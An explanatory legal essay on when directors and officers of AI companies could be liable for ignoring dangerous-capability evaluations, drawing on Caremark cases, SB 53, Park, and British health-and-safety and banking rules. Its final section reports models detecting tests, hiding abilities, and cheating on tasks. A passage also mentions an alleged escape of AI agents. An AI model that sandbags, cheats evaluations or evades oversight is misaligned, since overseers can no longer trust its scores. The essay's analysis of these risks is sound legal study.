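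Those reforms were largely why the next suit failed. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed their suit in August 2026. By then the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to routine reports that they called red flags. Zurn considered them yellow flags at best. Many described general risks of running a factory, and often they also explained how management was responding.

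In one of Zurn's examples, Boeing's directors learned from reports in 2022 and 2023 that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. According to the second report, corrective work had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw no sign that the board had to step in, because managers were working on the problem. By the same reasoning, a quarterly slide that shows a model nearing a biological threshold, alongside a list of safeguards in development, would probably not be a red flag. The head of safety's memo is different because she asks for a specific decision before a specific release. Zurn also worried that if every report counted as a red flag, shareholders could use thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty, which would discourage companies from reporting thoroughly.

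Officers owe a comparable duty, although O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) explains that no Delaware court had clearly held so until January 2023. The defendant in that case was the head of human resources at McDonald's. According to Justia's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, the company had disciplined him for sexual harassment in 2018 and dismissed him after another incident in 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had also ignored red flags about harassment elsewhere in the company. The court refused to dismiss the claim, holding that officers must oversee their own areas of responsibility. The head of research or head of safety at an AI company could therefore have a duty to report serious evaluation results to their superiors.

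Five weeks later the court dismissed the whole McDonald's suit, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. The case had established that officers owe a duty of oversight, but no officer paid anything. The court dismissed it for a procedural reason that would matter a great deal at an AI company.

### Bringing a derivative suit

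A shareholder who suspects that leaders ignored a safety warning usually begins by asking the company for documents under section 220 of Delaware's company statute. The Blue Bell claim relied on what was missing from such documents. After Zurn's 2021 Boeing decision, *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could give to shareholders.

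In 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. They can now generally get only formal records, such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. If a company has kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything further, such as emails, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular record is essential. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amending act in 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, but that challenge concerned the act's rules on deals with controlling shareholders. Shareholders might be unable to get a memo that went to the chief executive but never to the board. They could see that the minutes mentioned no warning, but might not be able to learn that one existed unless an employee or a regulator disclosed it.

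The shareholder must then satisfy the demand requirement. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder must either ask the board to sue or show with specific facts that at least half the directors could not consider that request impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. The court assesses each director separately, before the shareholder can question witnesses or demand wider evidence. The 2026 Boeing suit failed at this stage. The McDonald's suit did too, because the claims against the directors had failed, which left them free to decide whether the company should sue its former officer.

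This has an odd effect in variant A, where the chief executive read the memo and overrode it. The clearer it is that she alone was to blame, the harder it is for a shareholder to take the decision to sue her away from the board. Suppose she also hid the memo from an otherwise diligent board. The directors have done nothing wrong, so they control the claim against her. They might sue, but they might prefer to dismiss her quietly and avoid a trial about the company's most dangerous product.

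If a suit survives, the company's charter may still protect directors from damages for carelessness. This protection can cover even gross negligence but not disloyalty, which under *Stone* includes bad faith. Since 2022 companies have been able to give senior officers similar protection, but it does not apply in derivative suits. A chief executive could therefore owe the company damages for a grossly negligent release even though a director who approved it just as carelessly would owe nothing.

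Company reimbursement and insurance also protect leaders. When an outsider sues, a Delaware company can reimburse a leader for her legal expenses and any damages, provided she acted in good faith. In a derivative suit it can generally reimburse only her legal expenses, because otherwise the company would be paying damages to itself. Insurance covers much of the difference. Companies can buy it even for liabilities they could not reimburse, and policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court has made a final finding of it. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle before a judgment that could end the coverage. Boeing's directors did so, and the families of the crash victims received none of that settlement.

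### Whether a bad result is a red flag

An evaluation report can show that a model is dangerous without showing that the company is breaking the law. The difference matters a great deal in Delaware's courts, which give directors freedom to take business risks but not to let the company break the law. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed shareholders' claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the market for risky mortgages. The court relied on the business judgment rule, which presumes that leaders made a proper decision if they informed themselves, acted honestly and had no conflict of interest. Judges who already know how a risk turned out are poorly placed to decide whether it was sensible to take.

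A case about the software company SolarWinds is closer to AI. Hackers tampered with its software updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. Without a legal obligation, how much a company spends on stopping criminals is a business decision. An AI company's directors would argue the same about users who might misuse a model. Shareholders could answer that SolarWinds was itself a victim of the hackers, whereas the AI company would have supplied the attacker's tool.

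The SolarWinds judge said he could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for bad faith about a business risk. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that AI could provide one, because some of its risks are so severe. This is a weak basis for a lawsuit, since the shareholders lost the SolarWinds case and no Delaware court had yet found such an extreme case.

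Zurn's definition of a red flag covers a warning that the company was violating the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", meaning a disaster for the company. A memo that predicts mass casualties would seem to qualify. But she also cited a decision that required obvious and material legal violations, and she discounted many of Boeing's reports because they concerned business risk. A shareholder who relied on evidence of danger, without a legal violation, would be asking the court to go further than it has gone.

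The warning must also match what later went wrong, as in the Alaska manslaughter case. Boeing's directors had read about debris left inside aircraft, but the shareholders could not connect the debris to the missing bolts.

### When a company's own thresholds become law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, may supply the legal duty that these claims lack. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they set and test capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply in response, how they review the results when deciding on a release, and what internal governance ensures that these steps are carried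 out. The company chooses its own thresholds but has a legal duty to comply with them once it has adopted them.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about self-modifying AI systems, argues that the board's oversight duty at a company with such systems now rests on a statute as well as on the nature of the company's business. It acknowledges that no court has yet treated the safety of these systems as mission critical.

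The argument is strongest when the breach is clear. Suppose the framework forbids the release of a model above a threshold until a certain safeguard is in place. If the chief executive releases a model knowing that it is above the threshold and that the safeguard is not ready, she knowingly causes the company to break California law. Delaware law treats that as disloyal even when the company profits. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, Don Blankenship's coal company, the Court of Chancery wrote that a leader cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly having it seek profit by breaking the law. An AI executive therefore could not defend herself by showing that the fine cost less than a six-week delay. Massey's shareholders had a strong claim but collected nothing, because they lost the right to sue on Massey's behalf when another company bought it.

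Most real breaches would be less clear. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, and its leaders may reject their advisers' recommendation, so a shareholder would have to prove that the chief executive knew the safeguards fell short. The company can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it can rely on the new version immediately. A leader who relaxed a threshold the day before releasing a model might therefore have complied with the law, although the timing would be evidence of what she knew. The statute also may not bind OpenAI to a promise that appears in its *Preparedness Framework* but not in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote for California.

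SB 53's penalties do not apply to leaders. A developer that breaks its framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Either sum is small for a company with revenue in the billions. In a derivative suit, the breach would matter more than the fine, because shareholders could use the breach to show bad faith and then claim for the much larger losses from the disaster.

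New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties also fall on the developer, but the audits may matter more to directors than the fines. An internal test score shows what a model can do, whereas an auditor might report that the company has already broken its framework, which a board would find hard to call a yellow flag.

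Existing consumer law may cause the corporate trauma sooner. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but no director or officer. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits from the alleged conduct. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them could change the result in Delaware, where ignoring a sign may be bad faith but missing one is at most negligence.

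According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. If so, its leaders then had evidence of a problem with their monitoring as well as with their models. Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that evidence of a failing monitoring system can itself be a red flag. He is writing about companies that use AI to watch for misconduct, but the same reasoning gives directors cause to ask why they heard from an outsider what their own staff should have told them.

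### Who owns the company, and where it is incorporated

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors owe the ordinary duty of oversight and must also balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This balancing duty gives a board more freedom to delay a profitable model, but does much less to punish a board that refuses to. Members of the public cannot enforce it, and shareholders can do so only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest does not act in bad faith merely by striking the balance badly.

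OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it restructured in October 2025. It agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the directors of its public benefit corporation would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A director could therefore hardly justify a dangerous release by arguing that a delay would have cost investors money. The attorneys general would be the obvious people to enforce the agreement.

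Anthropic's filing to go public sets out a different arrangement, which Fortune described in October 2026. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders could not outvote the founders, but even those with small holdings could bring a derivative suit. They could sue only over conduct while they owned shares, so people who buy at the offering could not sue over earlier releases. The trust may also make suits harder to bring. A shareholder who wanted to skip the demand on the board could argue that the directors were beholden to the founders, but that argument is weaker when the trust elected most of them.

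The duties of directors and officers depend on where the company is incorporated, even if its offices are elsewhere. In Nevada, unless the charter provides otherwise, directors and officers owe damages only if their conduct involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, so it would be hard to win a case merely by showing that the board had no reporting system. Texas lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, and a 3% stake in a company worth a trillion dollars would be worth $30 billion. Both states' laws are relevant to AI companies because xAI was a Nevada corporation until SpaceX, a Texas corporation, bought it in February 2026.

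Britain and Australia are stricter, since directors there must take reasonable care and can be liable for ordinary negligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that directors must maintain systems that report material risks to the board, and that they ought to foresee harm from AI agents that staff use without approval. Australian law protects a business judgment only if it was informed. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian court found that directors had breached their duty by approving accounts that misclassified billions of dollars of debt, even though the company's managers and auditors had also missed the error. Delaware law would probably have protected the directors because they relied on those managers and auditors. The difference could matter to an AI company with a British or Australian subsidiary, although the subsidiary's directors may have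 little say over its American parent's release decisions.

### The four versions under company law

A derivative suit requires a loss to the company, so this example assumes that someone later uses the model in the kind of attack the tests predicted, and that the attack costs the company a lot of money.

In variant A, the chief executive's liability depends largely on what she thought the framework required. If she knew that it forbade the release, she knowingly broke California law, and a court could find bad faith without deciding how likely an attack had been. If the framework left the decision to her and she honestly believed the safeguards were adequate, she would rely on the business judgment rule and probably win. She also had a duty as an officer to report red flags to the board, so concealing the memo could be a breach even if the release was defensible. She would avoid liability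 on all of these grounds if an independent board declined to sue her.

Variant B, where she preferred another expert's view, favours her more. Delaware's statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's advice, if the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. The statute does not mention officers, but an officer can still cite the advice as evidence of good faith. Matera cautions that the protection does not extend to blind reliance, so how she chose and briefed the expert would matter here too. Even if a court accepted that she was sincere, shareholders could allege gross negligence, and the charter would not shield her from that claim in a derivative suit.

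Variant C fits more easily under company law than under criminal law. Her instruction to staff not to send her such results is close to the wording of the red-flag branch, which describes a leader who consciously fails to monitor a system and so disables herself from learning of problems. Shareholders would have to show that she knew she was neglecting her duty, but not that she believed a bad result was highly probable, as a federal prosecutor alleging wilful blindness must. If she gave the instruction because she received 400 emails a day, and asked a capable deputy to read the results and alert her to anything serious, she was delegating, which is part of her job. The same instruction would look much worse if nobody else had the authority to stop a release.

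The reporting-system branch was designed for cases like Variant D, in which no channel existed. Directors are more exposed here than under criminal law. A board with no safety committee, no regular reports and no discussion of dangerous capabilities in its minutes would look much like Blue Bell's. Shareholders would argue that safety is at least as critical to a company whose only product is a frontier model as it was to an ice cream maker. That argument would be harder to make against Alphabet, where AI is one business among several. SB 53 also helps shareholders, because it requires covered developers to have governance practices that implement the framework.

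Even so, total failure must be rare among companies that have to publish a framework. In a more realistic version of D, a committee meets four times a year, nobody has updated the procedure since a reorganisation, and the memo gets lost between two departments. General Motors was in that situation, and its directors won their case.

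## Criminal and regulatory liability that comes with the position

General Motors' directors won because a flawed reporting system seldom proves bad faith. Some criminal and regulatory rules require no proof of bad faith, and some require no proof of knowledge either. A leader's liability under these rules depends mainly on her job and whether she could have prevented the company's violation. The main US rule of this kind is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes from two Supreme Court cases about drugs and food. Britain has several such rules, most of which require more fault.

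### Dotterweich and Park

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to customers. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of mislabelled drugs and one of adulterated drugs. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts, although prosecutors had not proved that he knew about the adulterated drugs.

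In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the offence covers everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction, even if they did not know they were doing wrong. He reasoned that Congress had placed the risk of bad drugs on people who could at least find out about the problem, because customers had no way to protect themselves. He declined to list which employees have a responsible share, and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

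John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 the agency's inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore, and it wrote to him again in January 1972. Inspectors returned to Baltimore that March and found some improvement, but also more rodent-contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and argued that he had delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the January letter, he had asked the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the manager in Baltimore was already investigating. Park did not think he could have done anything more constructive. But he admitted that mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly".

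The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It held that a prosecutor must prove that the violation occurred, that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. Officers must look for violations and set up measures to prevent them.

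In a recklessness case, a warning proves that the leader knew of the risk. The prosecution in Park's case could prove the offence without the Philadelphia letter, but used it to rebut his defence by showing that he had reason to distrust the people and procedures he was relying on. An AI executive would be in a similar position if a bad result on an earlier model had reached her too late and she then relied on the same staff and procedure for the next one.

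An officer can defend himself by claiming that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The Court said that the law requires great foresight and vigilance but nothing "objectively impossible". It added that even if no president could supervise 874 shops from day to day, he could still deal with elementary sanitary problems in 16 warehouses. In dissent, Justice Stewart agreed with the majority's standard, which he took to be negligence. But he objected that the trial judge had never explained it to the jurors, and had in effect told them to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty.

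### Positive tests at Quality Egg

Whether the doctrine requires negligence mattered much more to Jack DeCoster, who owned an Iowa company called Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, than to Park, who paid $250. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) recounts that some tests of the company's hens and barns were positive for salmonella in 2006, and that positive results became more frequent until the autumn of 2010. Until July 2010, no law required Quality Egg to test its eggs after a positive barn test. It tested them once, in April 2009, after a salmonella outbreak at a restaurant that bought its eggs, and the sample was negative. The DeCosters also hired consultants, who recommended measures that had eliminated salmonella from the family's farms in Maine, but the DeCosters did not implement them effectively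 in Iowa. In 2010, contaminated eggs made about 56,000 people ill.

Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. The government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The judge still sentenced each man to three months in prison and fined him $100,000. He found that they "knew or should have known" the eggs needed more testing. He also considered a wider pattern of misconduct at Quality Egg, where employees had bribed an inspector and falsified records.

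The barn tests were much like dangerous-capability evaluations. A positive result suggested a danger but did not prove that any egg was contaminated, and the sensible response was to test further. The DeCosters went to prison partly because they did not do so, even though no specific rule required it at the time. If a similar doctrine applied to AI companies, a leader could not safely ignore a worrying score just because it was inconclusive, when a laboratory study might have settled the question. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because selling contaminated eggs was already an offence whatever the tests showed, whereas releasing a model with a dangerous ability generally is not.

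The three appeal judges disagreed about how much fault the doctrine requires. Judge Murphy upheld the sentences because the DeCosters had been negligent, but she wrote that the offence does not require a guilty mind. Judge Gruender read *Park* as requiring negligence for a conviction, and he agreed with the result only because the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Beam thought prison without a guilty mind was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so it is still unclear whether a jury could convict an officer who had taken reasonable care.

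### Why the doctrine covers so few companies

The doctrine makes officers liable only for an offence that the company has committed, and only if the legislature dispensed with proof of a guilty mind for that offence. American courts usually assume that a criminal statute requires a guilty mind even if it does not mention one. They make an exception for some laws that protect public health, but under the test the Eighth Circuit applied, the penalty must be relatively small, the conviction must not gravely damage the defendant's reputation, and Congress must have intended the result. The court accepted a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, contrasting it with a two-year felony that another appeals court had earlier held was too severe.

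Congress can also name officers expressly, as it did in the criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act. Without such a statute, prosecutors would struggle to extend the doctrine to AI. *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (Sepinwall, 2014) defends punishing executives for their companies' crimes even when they did not know of them, a position most scholars oppose. Yet even Sepinwall accepts that courts could not simply transfer the doctrine from food and drugs to another field. A breach of California's SB 53 carries only a civil penalty, so prosecutors could not use it to charge an officer with a crime.

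No official count of these prosecutions exists, but they appear to be rare, and prison terms rarer still. The Eighth Circuit cited two earlier prison terms, three months for a company president who shipped bad eggs in the 1940s and nine months for another executive in 2011. Sepinwall notes that in 2010 the head of the FDA promised to consider more misdemeanour prosecutions of executives. Johnson & Johnson issued a record number of drug recalls that year, but prosecutors charged none of its executives. The FDA later made such cases easier to start. Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied Food and Beverage Company Executives Face Risks of Prosecution* reports that the agency had removed from its manual a requirement that an executive know of the violation and take part in it.

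### Consent, connivance or neglect in Britain

Liability under section 37 of the British *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also requires an offence by the company. A director, manager or similar officer is guilty too if the company committed the offence with their "consent or connivance", or if it was "attributable to any neglect" on their part. Consent and connivance generally involve knowing what is happening and either agreeing to it or letting it continue. Verrico and Steele's *Most recent HSE statistics show limited action against management* says neglect includes failing to act on information that the officer should have had.

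Directors cannot escape a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they never learn the facts that would oblige them to act. Courts have settled this point, according to *Legal responsibilities of employers*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act. A convicted director can go to prison, for up to two years for the most serious offences, and a court can ban her from managing companies. If her own gross negligence causes a death, she can also be guilty of manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Unlike the usual American offence, it does not require that she was aware of the risk.

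Section 37 might already apply to some AI companies. Section 33 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes it an offence to breach the Act's general duties. One duty requires a business to protect the public from risks created by its work, so far as is reasonably practicable, and a company can breach it before anybody gets hurt. The question has some practical relevance because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But prosecuting a company under the Act for releasing a model would be novel. The company would reply that the danger came from criminals, and that Parliament had factories and building sites in mind when it passed the Act.

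British prosecutors use section 37 regularly but not often. Cedrec's *More prosecutions for senior managers* (2012) reports that the number of people prosecuted each year ranged from 10 to 43 over a twelve-year period, with the high in 2010/11. Verrico and Steele found that HSE brought 29 cases in 2018/19 and won 23. Nine of the people convicted received custodial sentences, some of which were suspended, and the longest was ten months. By comparison, HSE completed 246 prosecutions of all kinds in 2024/25, according to DAC Beachcroft.

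Verrico and Steele could not trace any director or manager of a large company among those convicted in 2018/19. In a small firm, the director may have personally decided not to buy a guard for a machine, so her neglect is easy to prove. In a large company, several layers of management separate the director from the machine, and each manager can say the problem was somebody else's job.

### Named managers in British banking

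After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament tried to solve that problem for banks. Under the senior managers regime, which began in March 2016, a bank must get a regulator's approval for its most senior staff and give each of them a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for that part of the business and take action against her if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that managers may delegate, but only to a suitable person whose work they continue to oversee. The usual penalties are a fine or a ban from the industry. The regulator must prove that the manager did not act reasonably. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had, but Financial Reporter's *'Reckless'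 senior bankers face jail under new law* reported that the government dropped this idea.

Few managers have lost such a case. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reported that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, had opened 34 investigations and completed one successful action in that time. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* describes a later fine, against the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, as only the third successful action by either regulator for breaching the regime's conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps.

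The first case about reasonable steps is instructive for AI companies. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, leaving many unable to use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check a supplier's assurance that it was ready. Some other cases concern candour rather than oversight. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend towards punishing managers who fail to tell regulators important information.

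Figures on recent cases conflict. Latham & Watkins' *Impactful Deterrence and Doing the Right Thing* (2026) counts six cases solely against individuals among the 23 the FCA opened between June and December 2025. Stephenson Harwood puts such cases at under 1% of new matters in the year to March 2026. The two law firms may be counting different things. An investigation of an individual does not necessarily concern a senior manager's oversight, and Latham & Watkins write that the industry is still waiting for a case that explains the duty properly. They also note that regulators consider the regime more successful as a deterrent than as a source of fines.

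The government is now loosening the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says that the government will repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators set their own requirements. The bill was at committee stage in the House of Lords in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Firms had complained of updating the statements for trivial reasons, such as temporary cover for an absent manager. An AI version of the regime would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because AI companies reorganise often.

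Parliament also created a crime for the worst cases. Under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, a senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail. She must have taken or agreed to the decision, or failed to take available steps to prevent it. She must also have been aware of a risk that it would cause the failure, and her conduct must have fallen "far below" what one could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

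This is close to recklessness but differs in two ways. The manager needs to be aware only of "a risk", which need not be substantial, although a jury would consider the risk's size when judging her conduct. She can also be guilty if she said nothing at the meeting, an omission that the Model Penal Code would usually not punish.

No one appears to have been prosecuted under section 36. Banks seldom fail, and when one does, it has usually made many bad decisions, so it is hard to prove that any one of them caused the failure. On the day the offence took effect, City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called it "an unworkable paper tiger". The parliamentary commission that proposed the offence expected convictions to be difficult but hoped that the threat would make managers pause for thought. Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, doubted that the offence would have a lasting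 effect if prosecutors never brought a case, or brought one and lost.

### What an AI version would have to specify

To adapt any of these rules for AI, a legislature would have to define the violation, the people responsible for it, their defence and the penalty. The table gives a close equivalent of each rule and keeps the existing penalties.

| Model | Violation | Who is responsible | Defence | Penalty |
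|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer | The company commits an offence, such as releasing a model above a legal threshold without the required safeguard | Anyone with authority to hold back the release | She had no power to prevent or correct the violation | Up to one year in prison; a fine |
| Section 37 | The same offence, or exposing the public to a risk that the company could reasonably have avoided | Directors and senior managers | None is necessary unless the prosecutor proves consent, connivance or neglect | Up to two years in prison; a fine; a ban from managing companies |
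| Senior managers regime | The company breaks a regulator's rule on testing or release | The manager whose written responsibilities cover it | She took reasonable steps | A fine; a ban from the industry |
| Section 36 | A release decision causes a disaster that the statute defines | A senior manager who made the decision, agreed to it or failed to try to stop it | She was unaware of the risk, or her conduct was not far below the standard | Up to seven years in prison |

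The violation is the hardest of the four to define. Experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, whereas a food inspector can see rodent droppings. If the offence is breaking the company's own framework, a leader can reduce her exposure by promising less. A legislature could avoid both problems by punishing procedural failures, such as releasing a model without running a required test or without first giving the result to a named person. An inspector could check either from the company's records. However, a company could follow the procedure perfectly and still release something dangerous.

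The legislature must also choose whom to hold responsible. Frankfurter's open-ended test would probably cover the chief executive and might cover a head of safety who could stop a release. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could argue that they only advise, unless they also belonged to the leadership that decides. Members of the board committee that can delay a release might be liable even though they are not officers. A written allocation like the one in banking would settle this in advance. It could make one person responsible for ensuring the tests happen and another responsible for the release. If the law required only the first, a company could give that job to someone too junior to stop a release.

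The defence of being powerless would need some changes to work well for AI. A leader can nearly always hold a model back, so she could rarely claim that she was unable to prevent its release. Yet users sometimes discover abilities that no available test had revealed. A fair statute would have to excuse a leader whose company ran the best tests available and found nothing. It would also have to define her duties once such an ability is discovered, since the company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

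The penalty has to match the fault. American courts tolerate convictions without a guilty mind partly because the sentences are short, while section 36 allows up to seven years in prison but requires proof that the defendant knew of the risk. A legislature that wanted long sentences for AI leaders would therefore have to restore most of the requirements that make recklessness hard to prove. Many of these leaders would barely notice a $100,000 fine but might care a great deal about being banned from running an AI company.

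### The four versions under these rules

Suppose a legislature had adopted these AI versions and the release in the hypothetical case violated them. For section 36, suppose also that the release led to the disaster the statute defines.

In variant A, where the chief executive read the memo and overrode it, she could be liable under every model. The responsible corporate officer doctrine would not require the prosecutor to prove that she understood the memo, although a judge would probably sentence her more harshly because she had read it. Under section 37, approving the release after reading the memo would be strong evidence of consent. The head of safety was allowed only to request a delay, so she could argue that she had no power to stop the release, and her memo would support her. The directors would be at greater risk than under a recklessness standard, because a strict reading of *Park*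 might make them guilty if they could have stopped the release, even though the chief executive hid the memo from them. On Gruender's reading, the prosecutor would also have to prove that they had been negligent.

In variant B, the chief executive preferred the view of an expert who thought the model safe. Her honest belief would defeat a charge of recklessness, but it would not matter under a strict reading of *Park*. The main issue at trial would then be whether the model had crossed the threshold. The prosecutor would have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, and the expert who reassured her could become the main witness for the defence. If the rule required negligence or neglect, she would have a good defence if she chose a competent expert and gave him all four results. Abarca's fine suggests that a regulator would also want to know how hard she had questioned him. She would probably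 be safe under section 36, since relying on a well-informed expert is unlikely to fall far below the standard.

Variant C, in which she told staff not to send her such results, would become much easier to prosecute. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, the prosecutor would have to prove only that she had the authority to stop the release and did not use it, regardless of what she suspected. Under section 37, her instruction could itself be the neglect. If she gave it because she received 400 emails a day, and asked a capable deputy to read the results, a strict reading of the rule would still make her guilty. A rule that required negligence would probably protect her, unless the deputy had already missed a bad result on an earlier model, which would put her in much the same position as Park. Section 36 would apply only if she was aware of some risk when the company decided to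 release the model.

The contrast with recklessness is greatest in variant D, where no channel existed to bring her the result. Under *Park*, her ignorance would not excuse her, since she had the authority to create a channel and a duty to set up measures to prevent violations. Under section 37, the prosecutor would have to show that the gap resulted from her own neglect, which could be difficult in a large company where several people might have been expected to notice it. The senior managers regime would make this easier if her written responsibilities included reporting test results. She would still escape liability under section 36, because she was not aware of any risk when the company released the model.

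## What an evaluation result proves about what a leader knew

Anyone who accuses an AI company's leader of ignoring a danger will probably need a test result to show that she knew about it or should have. Positive salmonella tests helped send food executives to prison. A positive dangerous-capability evaluation is harder to use as evidence, because it leaves more doubt about whether the danger was real and because the leader may have read only a short summary.

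### Why a score proves less than a salmonella test

A salmonella test looks for a known organism, and a second laboratory can check the result. AI testers cannot test for the danger as directly, because no responsible company would ask a novice to make a pathogen with a model's help. They use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. These can raise a false alarm if a model answers the questions well but would be little use to a novice in a laboratory. They can also miss a danger if a model does badly only because the testers have not found the best way to prompt it.

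Even an accurate score may not describe the product the company sells, because OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. A chief executive could admit she understood the score and still truthfully say she did not expect any attacker to defeat the safeguards.

Some models can detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and worried that this awareness weakens such assessments, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. A score can be falsely reassuring if the model hides an ability, or falsely alarming if it cheats on its tasks. Testers can look for both. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming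 on purpose.

The measurements can be very imprecise. In March 2026 METR estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a company had set a threshold at 24 hours, its leaders could have cited this result as evidence that the model was below it, and a prosecutor could have cited the same result to argue that the model might be far above it.

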